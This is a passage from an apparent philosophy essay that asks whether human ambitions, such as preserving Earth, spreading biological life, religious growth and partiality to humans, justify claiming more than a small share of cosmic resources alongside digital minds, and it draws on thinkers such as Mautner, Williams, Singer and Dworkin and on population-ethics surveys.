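Other philosophers disagree about what makes the bias reasonable. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) argues that it is reasonable because people become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of no great value, and losing them hurts. On this account, a scruffy football ground may deserve protection while fans are attached to it, but an equally good ground that nobody visits would not deserve protection for that reason. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) finds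 problems with explanations that appeal to people's attitudes, or merely to the fact that a thing already exists. He prefers an "object-affecting" explanation, which treats the loss of a valuable thing somewhat as person-affecting views treat harm to a person.

Either way, Cohen's bias concerns things that already exist. Building more cathedrals would not satisfy someone who wants to save Chartres. She needs few resources, but they have to be the right ones. Policy C sets how much humans get but not which part, so digital minds could still take Earth apart for materials, and even a trillion empty planets would not compensate her for that.

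Timing also matters here. Earth is a negligible part of the matter around 10<sup>20</sup> stars, but about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets. If digital minds and humans first divided only those planets, a 0.01% share for humans would equal about a twentieth of the Earth. A conservative therefore has good reason to ask that humans keep the whole Earth from the start, even though it would exceed their percentage at the time.

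Living practices such as languages need people as well as materials. Giving each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages a million speakers would take about seven billion people, fewer than are alive now. But wealth does not guarantee that anyone will want to speak them. *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003), a report by a UNESCO expert group, lists transmission between generations among its main tests of whether a language is safe. Parents might stop passing on Welsh because digital minds produce better entertainment in English, and giving humans a larger share of resources would not change that.

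The Amish show that a practice can last beside a much richer and more powerful society. About 400,000 of them live in North America, and they keep their own dialect and customs while controlling a tiny fraction of the continent's wealth. Their way of life lasts partly because they limit the technology they use and partly because most of their children choose to stay. The example is encouraging, but American law protects the Amish, and humans would need digital minds to protect them in a similar way.

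### Digital speakers and digital believers

Digital minds might help keep a practice alive. A digital nurse who spoke Breton could teach it to a child whose grandparents had died, and the child could later teach her own children. It is less clear whether the language would still be alive if the last human speaker died and a thousand digital minds went on telling jokes in it. Someone who valued Breton for its sounds, grammar and poetry might be content, but someone who valued it as her grandparents' language might feel, even if the digital minds were conscious and loved it too, that it had become an impressive recording.

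Some religions have membership rules that make it hard for a digital mind to join. The Catholic Church's Code of Canon Law allows only human beings to be baptised. In the early eighteenth century, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi concluded that a golem, a man-shaped creature that a sage brings to life from clay, could not be one of the ten men required for communal prayer.

Others have left the possibility open. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the computer scientist Alan Turing answered the objection that God gives immortal souls to humans and never to machines. He replied that this would limit God's power, and that people who built thinking machines would no more usurp that power than parents do by having children. The Dalai Lama, who unlike Turing is a religious authority, also declined to rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer, in conversations published as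 *Gentle Bridges* (1992). Pope Francis said in 2014 that the Church should not close its doors to a Martian who asked for baptism, though he was making a point about welcoming outsiders, not changing canon law.

A religion that admitted digital minds might still not want to count them all as converts. An engineer could design a mind to be certain of the Nicene Creed from its first moment and copy it a billion times. Traditions that value free assent would have reason to doubt that each copy counted as a convert.

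### Two groups that both want to spread

Many missionary ambitions have a limit. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus tells his disciples to teach all nations, and a Christian who wants everyone to believe would succeed completely if everyone did, whether there were a thousand people or 10<sup>24</sup>. If she counts only humans, she loses nothing under policy C. Her obstacle is that other people have other beliefs. If she thinks that digital minds have souls, policy C gives her far more people to convert, and she may be much further from success.

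Policy A cannot, however, fully satisfy two competing linear ambitions. Suppose two religious groups each want as many members as possible, and nobody can belong to both. When one group fills a planet with its own families, the other cannot use it. If they divide the resources equally, each gets 50% under A and 0.005% under C, so each still has reason to oppose C. But even without digital minds, each loses half of its maximum to the other.

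With more groups, competition among them matters as much as their competition with digital minds. If 10,000 cultures with unlimited ambitions shared the universe equally, each would get 0.01%, the same share that humanity as a whole gets under policy C. A member of one of those cultures who considers 0.01% intolerably little would have to say the same about their culture's share in a fair division among humans.

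A group that accepts digital members might even prefer C. Suppose, at Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio, the resources for one human life support 120 digital lives. If two groups would split the population equally under policy A, either would have more members under C if just over 0.4% of digital minds joined it. Both groups could recruit that share, so both could prefer C. They would still compete for the remaining 99%, since no number of members would satisfy either group.

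## Ambitions to spread biological life

Some people value living things as such and want there to be more of them, whether or not they are human or can feel anything. A digital mind might learn Breton or take up a religion, but it has no cells or genes, so a galaxy of happy digital minds may satisfy this ambition no more than a galaxy of rock would.

### Respect for living things

Biocentrism is the view in environmental ethics that every living thing counts morally in its own right. The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster gave an early argument for it in "On Being Morally Considerable" (1978), against the view that only beings capable of pleasure or pain count. He pointed out that pain evolved because it helps animals avoid threats to their lives, so it would be odd to give moral weight to pain but not to the life it protects. A tree needs water and sunlight even though it feels nothing when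 it goes without them, and Goodpaster concluded that being alive is enough to count morally.

Paul Taylor developed the view in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He described each organism as a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities tend towards its own survival and growth, so things can go well or badly for it. A gardener who cuts through an oak's roots harms the oak, whether or not anyone minds.

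This does not imply that there should be more oaks. The duties Taylor proposes are to avoid harming organisms, to leave them and their ecosystems alone, not to deceive wild animals (as a trapper does), and to make up for past wrongs. A person could fulfil all of them without sending a seed into space. Similarly, respect for humans forbids killing people but does not require anyone to have as many children as possible.

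An ambition to spread life depends on the further claim that a world with more life is better. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, supports part of this claim by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Routley. In his version, the last person on Earth knows that every other organism will die painlessly after her. She could save some of them with a fair amount of effort, but decides not to. Sivula expects most of us to think she acts wrongly, even though there are no other humans left for her to harm. He also finds it hard to believe that a world where life ends in 6,000 years is just as good as one where it ends in 6 billion.

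But a single lasting biosphere would satisfy both intuitions. Sivula notes that someone who values life may think that more is always better, that each addition matters less than the last, or that additions don't matter at all. He argues that a person unsure which view is right should favour spreading life, because it adds value on the first two views and its only drawback on the third is the resources it uses. This is a reasonable argument for launching a few cheap probes but a poor one for claiming most of the universe, because digital minds could then no longer use those resources.

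### Mautner's life-centred ethics

The chemist Michael Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), wants as much life as possible. He distinguishes biotic ethics, the view that the basic pattern of organic life is valuable, from panbiotic ethics, the view that we should maximise life in space and time and "incorporate in Life all the accessible resources".

In *Astroecology, cosmo-ecology, and the future of life*, Mautner (2014) counts something as alive only if its complex molecules keep reproducing themselves through cycles of DNA and protein. DNA carries the instructions for making proteins, and proteins help to copy the DNA. All known cells do this, but computers do not, so by this definition a digital mind adds nothing to the amount of life, however happy it is. It can only contribute by helping living things survive.

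Mautner measures the amount of life in kilogram-years, adding up the mass of living matter over the time it exists:

*BIOTA* = ∫ *M*(*t*) d*t*

A 50-kilogram person who lives for 100 years contributes 5,000 kilogram-years, as much as five tonnes of algae living for one year. Mautner says quality of life matters too, and that people may prefer to maximise conscious life, but the formula accounts for neither. The greatest possible total would come from converting all matter into biomass and making it last as long as possible. Since every extra kilogram counts equally, this is a linear ambition.

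Mautner's argument for spreading life starts from the observation that organisms behave as if their purpose were to survive and multiply. He reasons that if two things are the same in everything we can observe, they are the same in fact, so life really does have this purpose, and humans share it because they are alive. This is unconvincing because even a correct description of what organisms do doesn't settle what people ought to do. Evolution also made cuckoo chicks push their nest-mates out of the nest, and nobody concludes that people should act similarly. However, Mautner grants that all ethics are subjective, and a person can share his ambition without accepting his argument for it.

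### How much life space could support

To test whether organisms could live on asteroid material, Mautner and his colleagues grew them on meteorites. Algae grew in meteorite extracts, brine shrimp hatched in them, and asparagus tissue grew better with them than in water. Mautner rates the meteorites as about as fertile as farm soil. The asparagus also received sugar and nitrogen, so the experiment does not show that it could live on meteorite alone.

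Mautner (2005), in *Life in the Cosmological Future*, estimated how much life the solar system could support by comparing the nutrients in asteroids with those in living things. The nutrient that runs out first sets the limit, and in his calculation this is nitrogen. A kilogram of asteroid material contains enough nitrogen for about 60 grams of biomass, if engineers can extract all of it.

| Source of nutrients | Biomass | Compared with life on Earth now |
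|---|---|---|
| Earth today | 10<sup>15</sup> kg | 1 |
| Carbon-rich asteroids, using nutrients that dissolve in water | 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> kg | 5,000 times |
| Carbon-rich asteroids, using all nutrients | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> kg | 600,000 times |
| Comets, using all nutrients | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> kg | 6 billion times |

For the whole galaxy, Mautner gives an upper limit of 10<sup>48</sup> kilogram-years, assuming people turn all ordinary matter into biomass and then gradually use it as fuel. Life on Earth has so far amounted to at most 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> kilogram-years. Under policy C, a 0.01% share of the galaxy could therefore support about 10<sup>19</sup> times as much life as Earth has had so far, but someone who wants the maximum would still lose 99.99% of it.

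Mautner also cares about how long life lasts, which is a different aim. Suppose people turned the asteroids into biomass all at once and lost one ten-thousandth of it each year, for example through leaks into space. The last bacterium would die after about 824,000 years. If they built the biomass gradually, they could sustain roughly as much of it as Earth has today, and do so for five billion years. Both plans produce the same number of kilogram-years, but Mautner writes that it seems preferable for life to exist as long as possible.

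A small share could much more easily satisfy the aim of making life last. By his figures, all the matter in the galaxy could sustain about ten billion humans for 10<sup>37</sup> years, after which its protons would decay. A 0.01% share could sustain a million humans for just as long, and a larger share could not keep anyone alive after the protons decayed.

### Seeding other worlds

Directed panspermia is the deliberate seeding of other worlds with microbes. Mautner suggests using solar sails or comets to carry microbes to young solar systems, along with plant spores and the cysts of microscopic animals to give evolution a head start. Other supporters have somewhat different aims. Gros (2016), in *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets*, would seed planets that may not stay habitable long enough for their own life to become complex. Owe (2022), in *Greening the Universe*,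 argues for expanding into space to continue the whole story of life on and from Earth.

Launching the microbes might be cheap, since they multiply by themselves. Mautner thinks individuals or small groups could do it from space colonies. A 0.01% share would easily cover the expense. The conflict with digital minds begins after the microbes arrive, because nobody can then dismantle the planet for materials, or surround its star with solar collectors, without destroying what lives there.

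Many people who want to seed planets with life need only a few. Sivula wants life to outlast the Earth, which will remain habitable for perhaps another 1 to 3.5 billion years. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years. Mautner says that seeding a few hundred solar systems would secure life and leave hundreds of billions of stars untouched. The human share under policy C contains about 10<sup>16</sup> stars, so someone who wants to protect life from extinction has little reason to object to that policy.

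Seeding could also wipe out native life. Mautner would reduce this risk by choosing solar systems too young to have any. Mautner adds that if microbes from Earth did meet other life, the two might merge and "life will benefit". The second reply is too optimistic. As Sivula notes, rabbits and foxes badly damaged Australia's ecology, and those animals at least shared a distant ancestor with the species they harmed. Choosing sterile planets is a better answer, if people can identify them from a distance.

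### Suffering on seeded worlds

Microbes sent to other planets might evolve into animals that can suffer. Gary O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that if they did, sending them would probably do more harm than good. Suffering is common among wild animals on Earth, and he thinks natural selection would make it common elsewhere too.

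A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a season. If the population is stable, an average of two offspring per pair survive to breed, so thousands die for each one that lives. Many die before they can feel anything, but most of the others starve, fall ill or get eaten. Kahane writes in *Was Evolution Worth It?* that evolution has already involved the suffering of quadrillions of sentient beings.

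Nobody knows whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature. O'Brien's second argument, which does not depend on the answer, is that people who create sentient beings have duties to them, as parents do to their children. Nobody could fulfil those duties to animals that evolve billions of years later on a planet light years away.

A biocentrist could accept all this and reply that life is valuable enough to outweigh the suffering. Sivula mentions this reply but doubts that it would persuade anyone already worried about suffering. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* objects that it would be presumptuous to bring an animal into a painful life for a reason unrelated to how its life feels. That seems right about animals. Someone who only wanted more biomass could avoid the problem by growing algae in tanks and making sure that nothing sentient evolved, which would require supervising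 the tanks for as long as they lasted.

The same essay argues that suffering could be a reason not to create new wildlife without being a reason to get rid of the wildlife on Earth, just as the wrongness of conceiving a child one intends to abandon doesn't make it right to kill orphans. A person can therefore consistently want to protect the Earth's forests and oppose planting new ones around other stars.

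Sivula concluded in 2022 that humanity should wait until research settles more of these questions, and still argues for caution in *Essays in space ethics* (2025). Soryl and Sandberg call for a temporary moratorium in *To seed or not to seed* (2025), although Sandberg writes in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that one of them leans towards biocentrism and the other towards the view that only welfare counts. A biocentrist who agrees to wait has reason to ask digital minds to leave some suitable planets alone in the meantime.

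### Whether unconscious life has value

Sivula reports a test that the astrobiologist Charles Cockell proposed. People must choose whether to create a planet with life or one without it, and which of the two to destroy. Cockell expects most people to create the living planet and destroy the lifeless one, and infers that the living planet is more valuable.

People may favour it for other reasons, though. A living planet might be beautiful or scientifically interesting, and something on it might one day think and feel. To remove these reasons, suppose the planet has only bacteria, which will never evolve into anything else and which nobody will ever see. Some people would still prefer it to bare rock, but probably much less strongly, and that preference seems a weak reason to claim a galaxy.

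The philosopher Peter Singer doubts that plants have interests. He argues that we could say a river strives to reach the sea as easily as we say a tree seeks the light. A biocentrist can reply that a tree has roots because roots helped its ancestors survive, while no part of a river exists because it helped earlier rivers reach the sea. This is a fair answer to Singer about what can be good for a tree, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to make more trees.

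Sivula uses "weak biocentrism" for views that value only complex or sentient life. If a weak biocentrist values organisms because they can feel, she should also value digital minds that can feel, and policy C may give her nearly everything she wants. If she values only sentient beings made of cells, she has to explain why being made of cells matters.

### Machines, simulations and nature reserves

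Suppose engineers build machines that mine asteroids, copy themselves and evolve by passing on small changes. These machines would have no genes or proteins, so they would not be alive by Mautner's 2014 definition. But Taylor left open whether self-regulating machines could have a good of their own. If they can, someone who wants as many beings with a good of their own as possible might be happy with what digital minds could build.

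Flourishing digital minds would not satisfy Mautner, because he wants to continue "our family" of organic life. He would accept humans with extra organs, or microbes with new kinds of amino acid, as long as genes and proteins kept reproducing each other. Sivula calls the view that life with the same origin as ours has special importance "originism". Someone who holds this view because of kinship may care no more about unrelated aliens than about digital minds.

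A simulated rainforest could reproduce every species and every interaction between them and still contain no biomass. It might satisfy someone who loves forests for their complexity, but it would add nothing to Mautner's total. If the simulated animals could feel, the forest might also contain as much suffering as a real one. Brian Tomasik, whose essay covers virtual worlds as well as terraforming, warns that many animals in new Darwinian ecosystems would suffer enormously.

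Digital minds could also look after real forests. Mautner thinks biological brains should stay in control because they have a vested interest in keeping organic life going. But humans have driven many species extinct despite that interest, so a digital conservationist might do better. Mautner also holds that a danger to all life is an infinite risk, which nothing finite can justify. This principle doesn't settle who should be in control, because humans with powerful technology could also destroy all life. It also fits badly with his own estimates, which imply that only a finite amount of life could ever exist.

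Conserving the Earth's biosphere takes one planet and the sunlight that falls on it. If the Earth is among the 10<sup>15</sup> habitable planets in the human share, a conservationist could keep it and leave the rest for other uses. Someone who wants life on every habitable planet could fill only one in ten thousand with the human share, and would need digital minds to keep reserves on the others. Digital minds might agree, because a reserve like the Earth would take little of their energy. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

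Someone who wants to maximise biomass would get only a tiny fraction of what they want from a reserve on every habitable planet. The comets around the Sun could support more than a billion times the mass of life on Earth, so this person would still want to use them, and then the rest of the matter in the galaxy.

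## Whether partiality to humans supports an unlimited claim

Someone who wants to fill the galaxies with humans may one day have to defend this to digital minds, who might need the resources at least as much as humans do. The likely defence is that people are allowed to favour their own kind. Even if they are, this might justify only a limited claim to those resources. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether people may favour humans at all. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, argues that being human matters morally, but does not try to settle when it should count or how much.

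### Loyalty to the species

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans on the ground that they are more important *to us*. He thought this was enough, and denied that anything is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. When people hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how rational or self-aware those humans are.

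Critics call partiality to humans speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replied that racists who had to defend themselves rarely thought a person's race was reason enough, so they made up further claims, for example about intelligence. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. He admitted that partiality to humans could still be a prejudice.

He then imagined benevolent aliens who are better than humans at running peaceful societies and offer to painlessly remove our prejudices, along with parts of our culture. Some people would collaborate on principle, while others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams compared the resisters to Basque separatists, and concluded that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea people already have. He thought that if the aliens decided the universe would be better without humans, the only question left would be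 "Which side are you on?"

Grau quotes Peter Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever decide to remove humanity, but said that people should accept the decision if it really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

They also disagreed about the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who takes in everyone's suffering equally and whose judgement is supposed to correct human bias. Williams argued that anyone who felt all that suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that the observer would feel the world's happiness too, though Grau doubts that this would be much consolation. Whoever is right about the present world, Williams's objection is weaker in a world of digital minds, because engineers might build billions that never suffer.

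The loyalty in Williams's example is defensive. His resisters want to stop outsiders from remaking human life. Similarly, a Basque who wants her culture to survive need not want it to take over France. Williams suggested that humans and aliens too different to live together might agree to keep their distance and not attack each other, and Policy C could resemble such an agreement.

Someone who wants unlimited human expansion could reply that Williams does not set a limit either, and that if people need no further reason to favour humans, perhaps they need none to want ever more of them. But Williams also pointed out that animals cannot ask humans to justify themselves, and that anyone who treated intelligent aliens the same way would have "seriously underestimated the problem". Digital minds could ask why humans should have everything, and they could be just as loyal to their own kind. If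 loyalty justified unlimited claims, it would justify theirs too, and the two sides could only fight. Williams quoted the philosopher Max Stirner on a man attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself." That reasoning makes sense for someone whose life is in danger, but it does not apply to someone who has a million galaxies and wants another.

### Singer's test for partiality

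Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, an essay about obligations to foreigners, asks which kinds of partiality an impartial person could accept. He accepts partiality to one's children because suppressing parental love would cause a great deal of guilt, and because children usually do better with loving parents than with paid staff. Parental love is also hard to suppress. When some early Israeli kibbutzim raised all their children together and frowned on parents who showed special love for their own, mothers still crept into the nursery at night to hold their children. He rejects partiality to one's race because it has led to terrible crimes and done little good, and because people can give it up, as many white Americans in the South did after desegregation.

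Singer would allow as much partiality as these goods require, "but no more". Parents should meet their children's needs and make them feel loved, but they don't have to satisfy every desire while others are in much greater need. By the same standard, humans could probably favour each other in their families and communities, but they could hardly claim most of the universe for people who do not exist yet, since nobody's love or friendship depends on it.

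However, Singer's test could also rule out the small share. Parental love passes because the world would be worse without it, but a total utilitarian thinks the world would be slightly better if super-beneficiaries used everything. Humans could then keep their 0.01% only if taking it did more harm than good, for example by starting a war. Anyone who thinks humans may keep enough to live on even if this lowers total well-being needs a reason closer to Williams's.

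### Reasons to remain human

The philosopher Nicholas Agar offers another way to favour humans without saying they matter more than everyone else. In *Humanity's End*, Agar (2010) argues that the value of experiences is relative to species, so humans have a strong reason to remain human even if radical enhancement would give them abilities far beyond ours. He does not oppose all enhancement, and *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), an introduction to the book, notes that he had earlier defended a liberal position on positive eugenics, which aims to promote desirable traits.

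If Agar is right, a woman can reasonably prefer her own marriage to a kind of bliss that only digital minds could feel. That gives her a reason to keep the marriage, but owning a galaxy would not improve it. Digital minds would also have good reason to want whatever is valuable for *them*. If value is relative to species, it is hard to see how that would give humans the stronger claim to resources that both could use.

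Shulman and Bostrom also cite Agar for the argument that humans have at least a human-relative moral reason not to create superior beings, because such beings would have a dominant claim to resources once they existed. This seems a better argument for policy A than any that dismisses the interests of digital minds, because a mind that never exists has no interests to override. But it is no help in deciding how to divide resources if digital minds already exist, and it is much weaker if humans can count on keeping enough to live very well.

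### Power, community and species

Once digital minds exist, humans might base their claim on power. Contractarian theories derive moral rules from an agreement that the parties would accept, and some of them imply that humans could claim a great share if they were much stronger than digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom worry that letting bargaining power decide how much each party's interests count comes close to saying that might makes right. Relying on this principle would also be dangerous for humans, because it would leave them with very little if digital minds became stronger.

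Community might be a better basis for partiality. Most states spend more on their own citizens than on foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more. But partiality based on community could favour some digital assistants over distant humans. It also seems to justify things like pensions and hospitals more easily than conquest. A country whose citizens already have excellent hospitals cannot use their health as a reason to seize its neighbour's land.

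An appeal to species alone would exclude digital assistants, but it looks more like a doctrine of racial supremacy. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once widely accepted similar positions and used them to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They allow that humans may have different duties to digital minds very unlike humans. But this would not justify treating an upload worse than a human, or discounting a mind because its needs are greater than ours. Their warning applies most strongly to unlimited claims, because such doctrines helped people take others' land and labour, but it does not prove that all partiality to humans is wrong.

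Shulman and Bostrom still think preserving human property and privileges could be defensible as a compromise. They compare it with protecting minorities that are expensive to support, including "the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family". These comparisons support a secure place for humans better than they support human control of nearly everything. Hardly anyone thinks white rhinos should have all the world's land, and the public grant to the British monarchy is less than 0.01% of national income.

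Designers might try to avoid the conflict by building digital minds that want humans to have special privileges. Shulman and Bostrom think this might be acceptable, partly because programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and there may be no natural default. But they worry that it resembles genetically engineering children to have particular attitudes. Bostrom and Shulman add that consent is not a reliable safeguard if someone has engineered it. So if digital minds were designed to be glad that humans own everything, their approval would not show that humans are entitled to it.

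### Why partiality runs out

Reasons to favour someone usually come from a relationship with a particular person or group. Suppose a nurse leaves work early because her son is ill. When he recovers, she has less reason to put him ahead of her patients, even though she loves him just as much. Loyalty to humanity seems similar. It can justify keeping humans safe and giving them very good lives, but as humans get those things, it provides less and less reason to take resources from others. Scheffler's and Frick's reasons for wanting humanity to survive do not require it to keep growing.

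Giving humans extra weight does not by itself remove this limit. Suppose human well-being grows as the logarithm of human resources, *x*, while digital minds get *k* units of well-being from each unit of what remains. Someone who counts human well-being *m* times as much would choose *x* to maximise:

*m* ln *x* + *k*(*R* − *x*)

If total resources, *R*, are large enough, the best amount for humans is *x* = *m*/*k*. This amount is ten times larger if humans count ten times as much, but it stays the same if *R* is a hundred times larger. This kind of partiality therefore supports a fixed amount for humans, which is a shrinking share of the total as *R* grows.

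The result is very different if human value grows linearly with resources. The person then maximises *mx* + *k*(*R* − *x*), which means giving everything to humans if *m* is greater than *k*, and everything to digital minds if *k* is greater. With Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120 to 1, humans would get the whole universe if they counted 121 times as much, and nothing if they counted 119 times as much. So heavy partiality supports an unlimited claim only when someone also believes that human good keeps growing with resources, and a person can love existing people without believing that.

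The calculation assumes that additional well-being for digital minds never loses value. If their well-being also counted logarithmically, humans would get a fixed share of resources, as in one version of Hong's group prioritarianism.

Security is a more serious exception. If nothing else would protect humans, their need for safety could justify giving them a very large share of resources. This justification would weaken if they had laws and institutions they could trust, and it would never justify using the resources to create as many humans as possible.

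A person can also be partial to a project, and some projects have no end. A man who has spent forty years encouraging people to settle space may care about human expansion for its own sake. This gives him a good reason to spend his own money on it, but it gives others much less reason to let him have their resources, especially digital minds who need those resources themselves.

### A parent who wants unlimited descendants

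Parents have some of the strongest reasons for partiality, so a father who wants as many descendants as possible is a hard case. His love for his three children justifies giving them food, a home and much of his time. It does not give him the same reason to have a fourth, because that child does not yet exist for him to love. But if he has a fourth, that child will need as much as the others did. If he kept having children, their limited claims could add up to an unlimited one.

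His concern might fade with distance, but perhaps not fast enough. If he and each of his descendants have four children with someone outside the family, he will have more than a million descendants in the tenth generation. Suppose his concern for each descendant is proportional to their relatedness to him, which halves with each generation. Because the number of descendants quadruples, his total concern for each generation is still twice that for the one before. If everyone had two children instead, the total would be the same for every generation.

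Family love does not really follow this formula, though. Singer defends relationships with people one knows, and the father will never meet his tenth-generation descendants. They will have needs of their own, but the question for now is whether he may claim resources in advance so that they can exist.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would then limit reproduction, for example by issuing permits or requiring parents to set aside enough money in advance for each child's needs. They think similar limits could be fair for digital minds. If the father wants digital minds to limit their numbers so that they do not crowd out humans, he cannot fairly demand unlimited room for his own descendants.

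### Keeping what one owns

A person can avoid all these limits by appealing to property rights instead of partiality. As Shulman and Bostrom note, many deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even if they have good results, let people keep their possessions and forbid others to redistribute them. On a strict version of this view, a woman may keep her second yacht while her neighbour goes hungry. Humans who owned a galaxy could likewise keep it even if digital minds needed it far more, because the right does not depend on how much the owners need or already have.

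Property rights are a much better defence of unlimited holdings than partiality is, but nobody owns the distant galaxies yet. Robert Nozick, who defended strong property rights, held that people may claim unowned things only if this leaves others no worse off than if the things had remained free for anyone to use. Humans who claimed every galaxy just before digital minds could reach them might break this condition, although it is unclear how it applies to minds that do not exist yet.

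Property rights also do not depend on species. If digital minds work faster and better than humans, they may fairly earn most of the world's wealth, and on this view it would be wrong for humans to take it. Humans might also have acquired some of their own wealth unfairly. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, so fortunes made by forcing digital minds to work would be open to challenge. Property rights could therefore support policy A, or something close to policy C, depending on how humans and digital minds acquired their wealth.

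### Wishes about what others get

Suppose humans and digital minds want to divide unowned resources fairly, and the strength of everyone's preferences matters. The man who wants as many human lives as possible might then say that the division should reflect how badly he wants them. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason to reject this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguished *personal* preferences, about what we ourselves do or get, from *external* preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that a society that treats people with equal respect should ignore external preferences, because counting them amounts to double counting.

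For example, suppose ten humans and a thousand digital minds all need the same amount of power from one station. If only personal preferences count, there are ten human claims against a thousand digital ones, a ratio of 1 to 100. Now suppose everyone also wants their own kind to have the power, and these wishes count as much as personal ones. Each human's claim then has ten supporters, and each digital mind's has a thousand, so the ratio becomes 100 to 1,000,000, or 1 to 10,000. If digital minds are likely to outnumber humans, people who want to protect humans therefore have a strong reason not to count such wishes.

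The same rule discounts the total utilitarian's wish that digital minds should have the galaxies. That wish is also about what others get, so it deserves no extra weight for being strong. She might answer that she is making a moral judgement about which outcome is best, not reporting a preference. The man can say the same if he believes that human lives make the universe better. Their dispute is then about whose moral view is true, and the strength of their wishes does not settle it.

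Ignoring both wishes can still leave her better off than him. If digital minds already exist, their own personal preferences count whether or not she cares about them. The future humans he wants to create have no preferences yet. If neither population existed, Dworkin's rule would not support creating either one, so the outcome may depend heavily on who exists before the division.

The rule has trouble with wishes that are both personal and external. A woman who wants to live among Breton speakers wants something for herself, but she can have it only if other people speak Breton. Ignoring her wish completely seems unfair. The man has a weaker case, even if he says that he too wants something for himself, to live in a universe full of humans. He could have human neighbours, friends and cities with a tiny share of resources, and the lives in galaxies he will never visit would make no difference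 to how he lives.

Dworkin's rule also concerns how a society divides resources, not how people use their portions. The man could spend his portion on human families, and the total utilitarian could spend hers on digital minds.

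## What people say and do about such ambitions

People who want as many human lives as possible may be rare. Most people in surveys favor having more happy people only up to a point, and most parents stop after a few children. But respondents in the surveys below didn't have to choose between policies A and C, so the surveys are only indirect evidence of how many people the small-share proposal would disappoint.

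### How many happy people are enough

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, came close to testing for a linear ambition. They asked 402 Americans to compare pairs of civilisations, one ten times as large as the other. Both civilisations would last for millions of years, and everyone in them would live a life of bliss. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger one), with 4 meaning no preference.

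| Choice | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people or 10,000 | 5.1 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.3 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.7 |

Someone with a linear ambition would always choose the larger civilisation. These answers look more like Hurka's view that extra people add less value as the population grows, except that here the extra people eventually seemed to make things slightly worse. The median ideal population was 1.5 million, and the human share under policy C could support vastly more people than that.

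The researchers told participants that overcrowding would not be a problem and excluded those who did not accept this, but several still mentioned overcrowding in their comments. The instructions also left open whether other humans lived elsewhere, so 1.5 million need not be anyone's ideal for humanity as a whole. An average can also hide a minority who want as large a population as possible. Answers to the last question had a standard deviation of about two points, as they would if spread evenly from 1 to 7. Many participants must therefore have preferred ten billion, and some of them might have wanted ten trillion.

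An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears gives some idea of how large that minority could be. He asked people to rank populations of "10 billion" and "many more". Caviola and colleagues report that 46% thought the larger population was better if everyone had an excellent life, and 35% if everyone had a merely good one. These figures are at best an upper limit, because a person can think more happy people would be better without wanting as many as possible, let alone wanting to take resources from others to create them.

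In a sample of 369 Americans, people on average judged that adding a very happy person makes the world better, whereas strict person-affecting views imply that it is morally neutral. Those who imagined adding the person to an empty world rated the change 5.6 on average, where 4 meant no better or worse. Those who imagined adding the same person to a world of ten billion rated it 4.7. Stijn Bruers, an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, has only weak confidence in this finding because he expects the answers to depend on which other populations people could choose.

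Few participants seemed to be total utilitarians, even about humans. In another experiment, they chose between 1,000 people at the highest possible level of happiness and a billion people half as happy. The second group would have 500,000 times as much total happiness, yet participants leaned towards the first. Those whom the researchers had told to think long and hard leaned less strongly. Some participants may not have seen how much happiness they were giving up, since only about a third of participants in a similar experiment could calculate a population's total.

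People also seem to give extra weight to suffering. When Caviola and colleagues described happiness and unhappiness as equally intense, participants thought on average that about 61% of people's lives or time would have to be happy for a world to be better than nothing. People may demand far more before creating a world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a finding that people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. The Center campaigns to reduce suffering, so it has an interest in this result. But if the ratio is roughly right, many people would judge policy C mainly by how many digital minds it left miserable.

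### Whether people want humanity to survive

Far more people want humanity to survive than want there to be as many humans as possible. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143. In each sample, 66–70% said that human extinction within the next century would be bad, 6–9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The researchers did not ask about AI successors, so the people who called extinction good may not have wanted digital minds to take over.

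Someone who wanted as many human lives as possible would treat even a small risk of extinction as the world's most urgent problem, because extinction would prevent nearly all possible future lives. The median American participant thought the risk this century would have to reach 30% before reducing it should be society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. When Americans ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth on average, after law and order and ahead of transport. These results are hard to reconcile with a widespread linear ambition for human lives.

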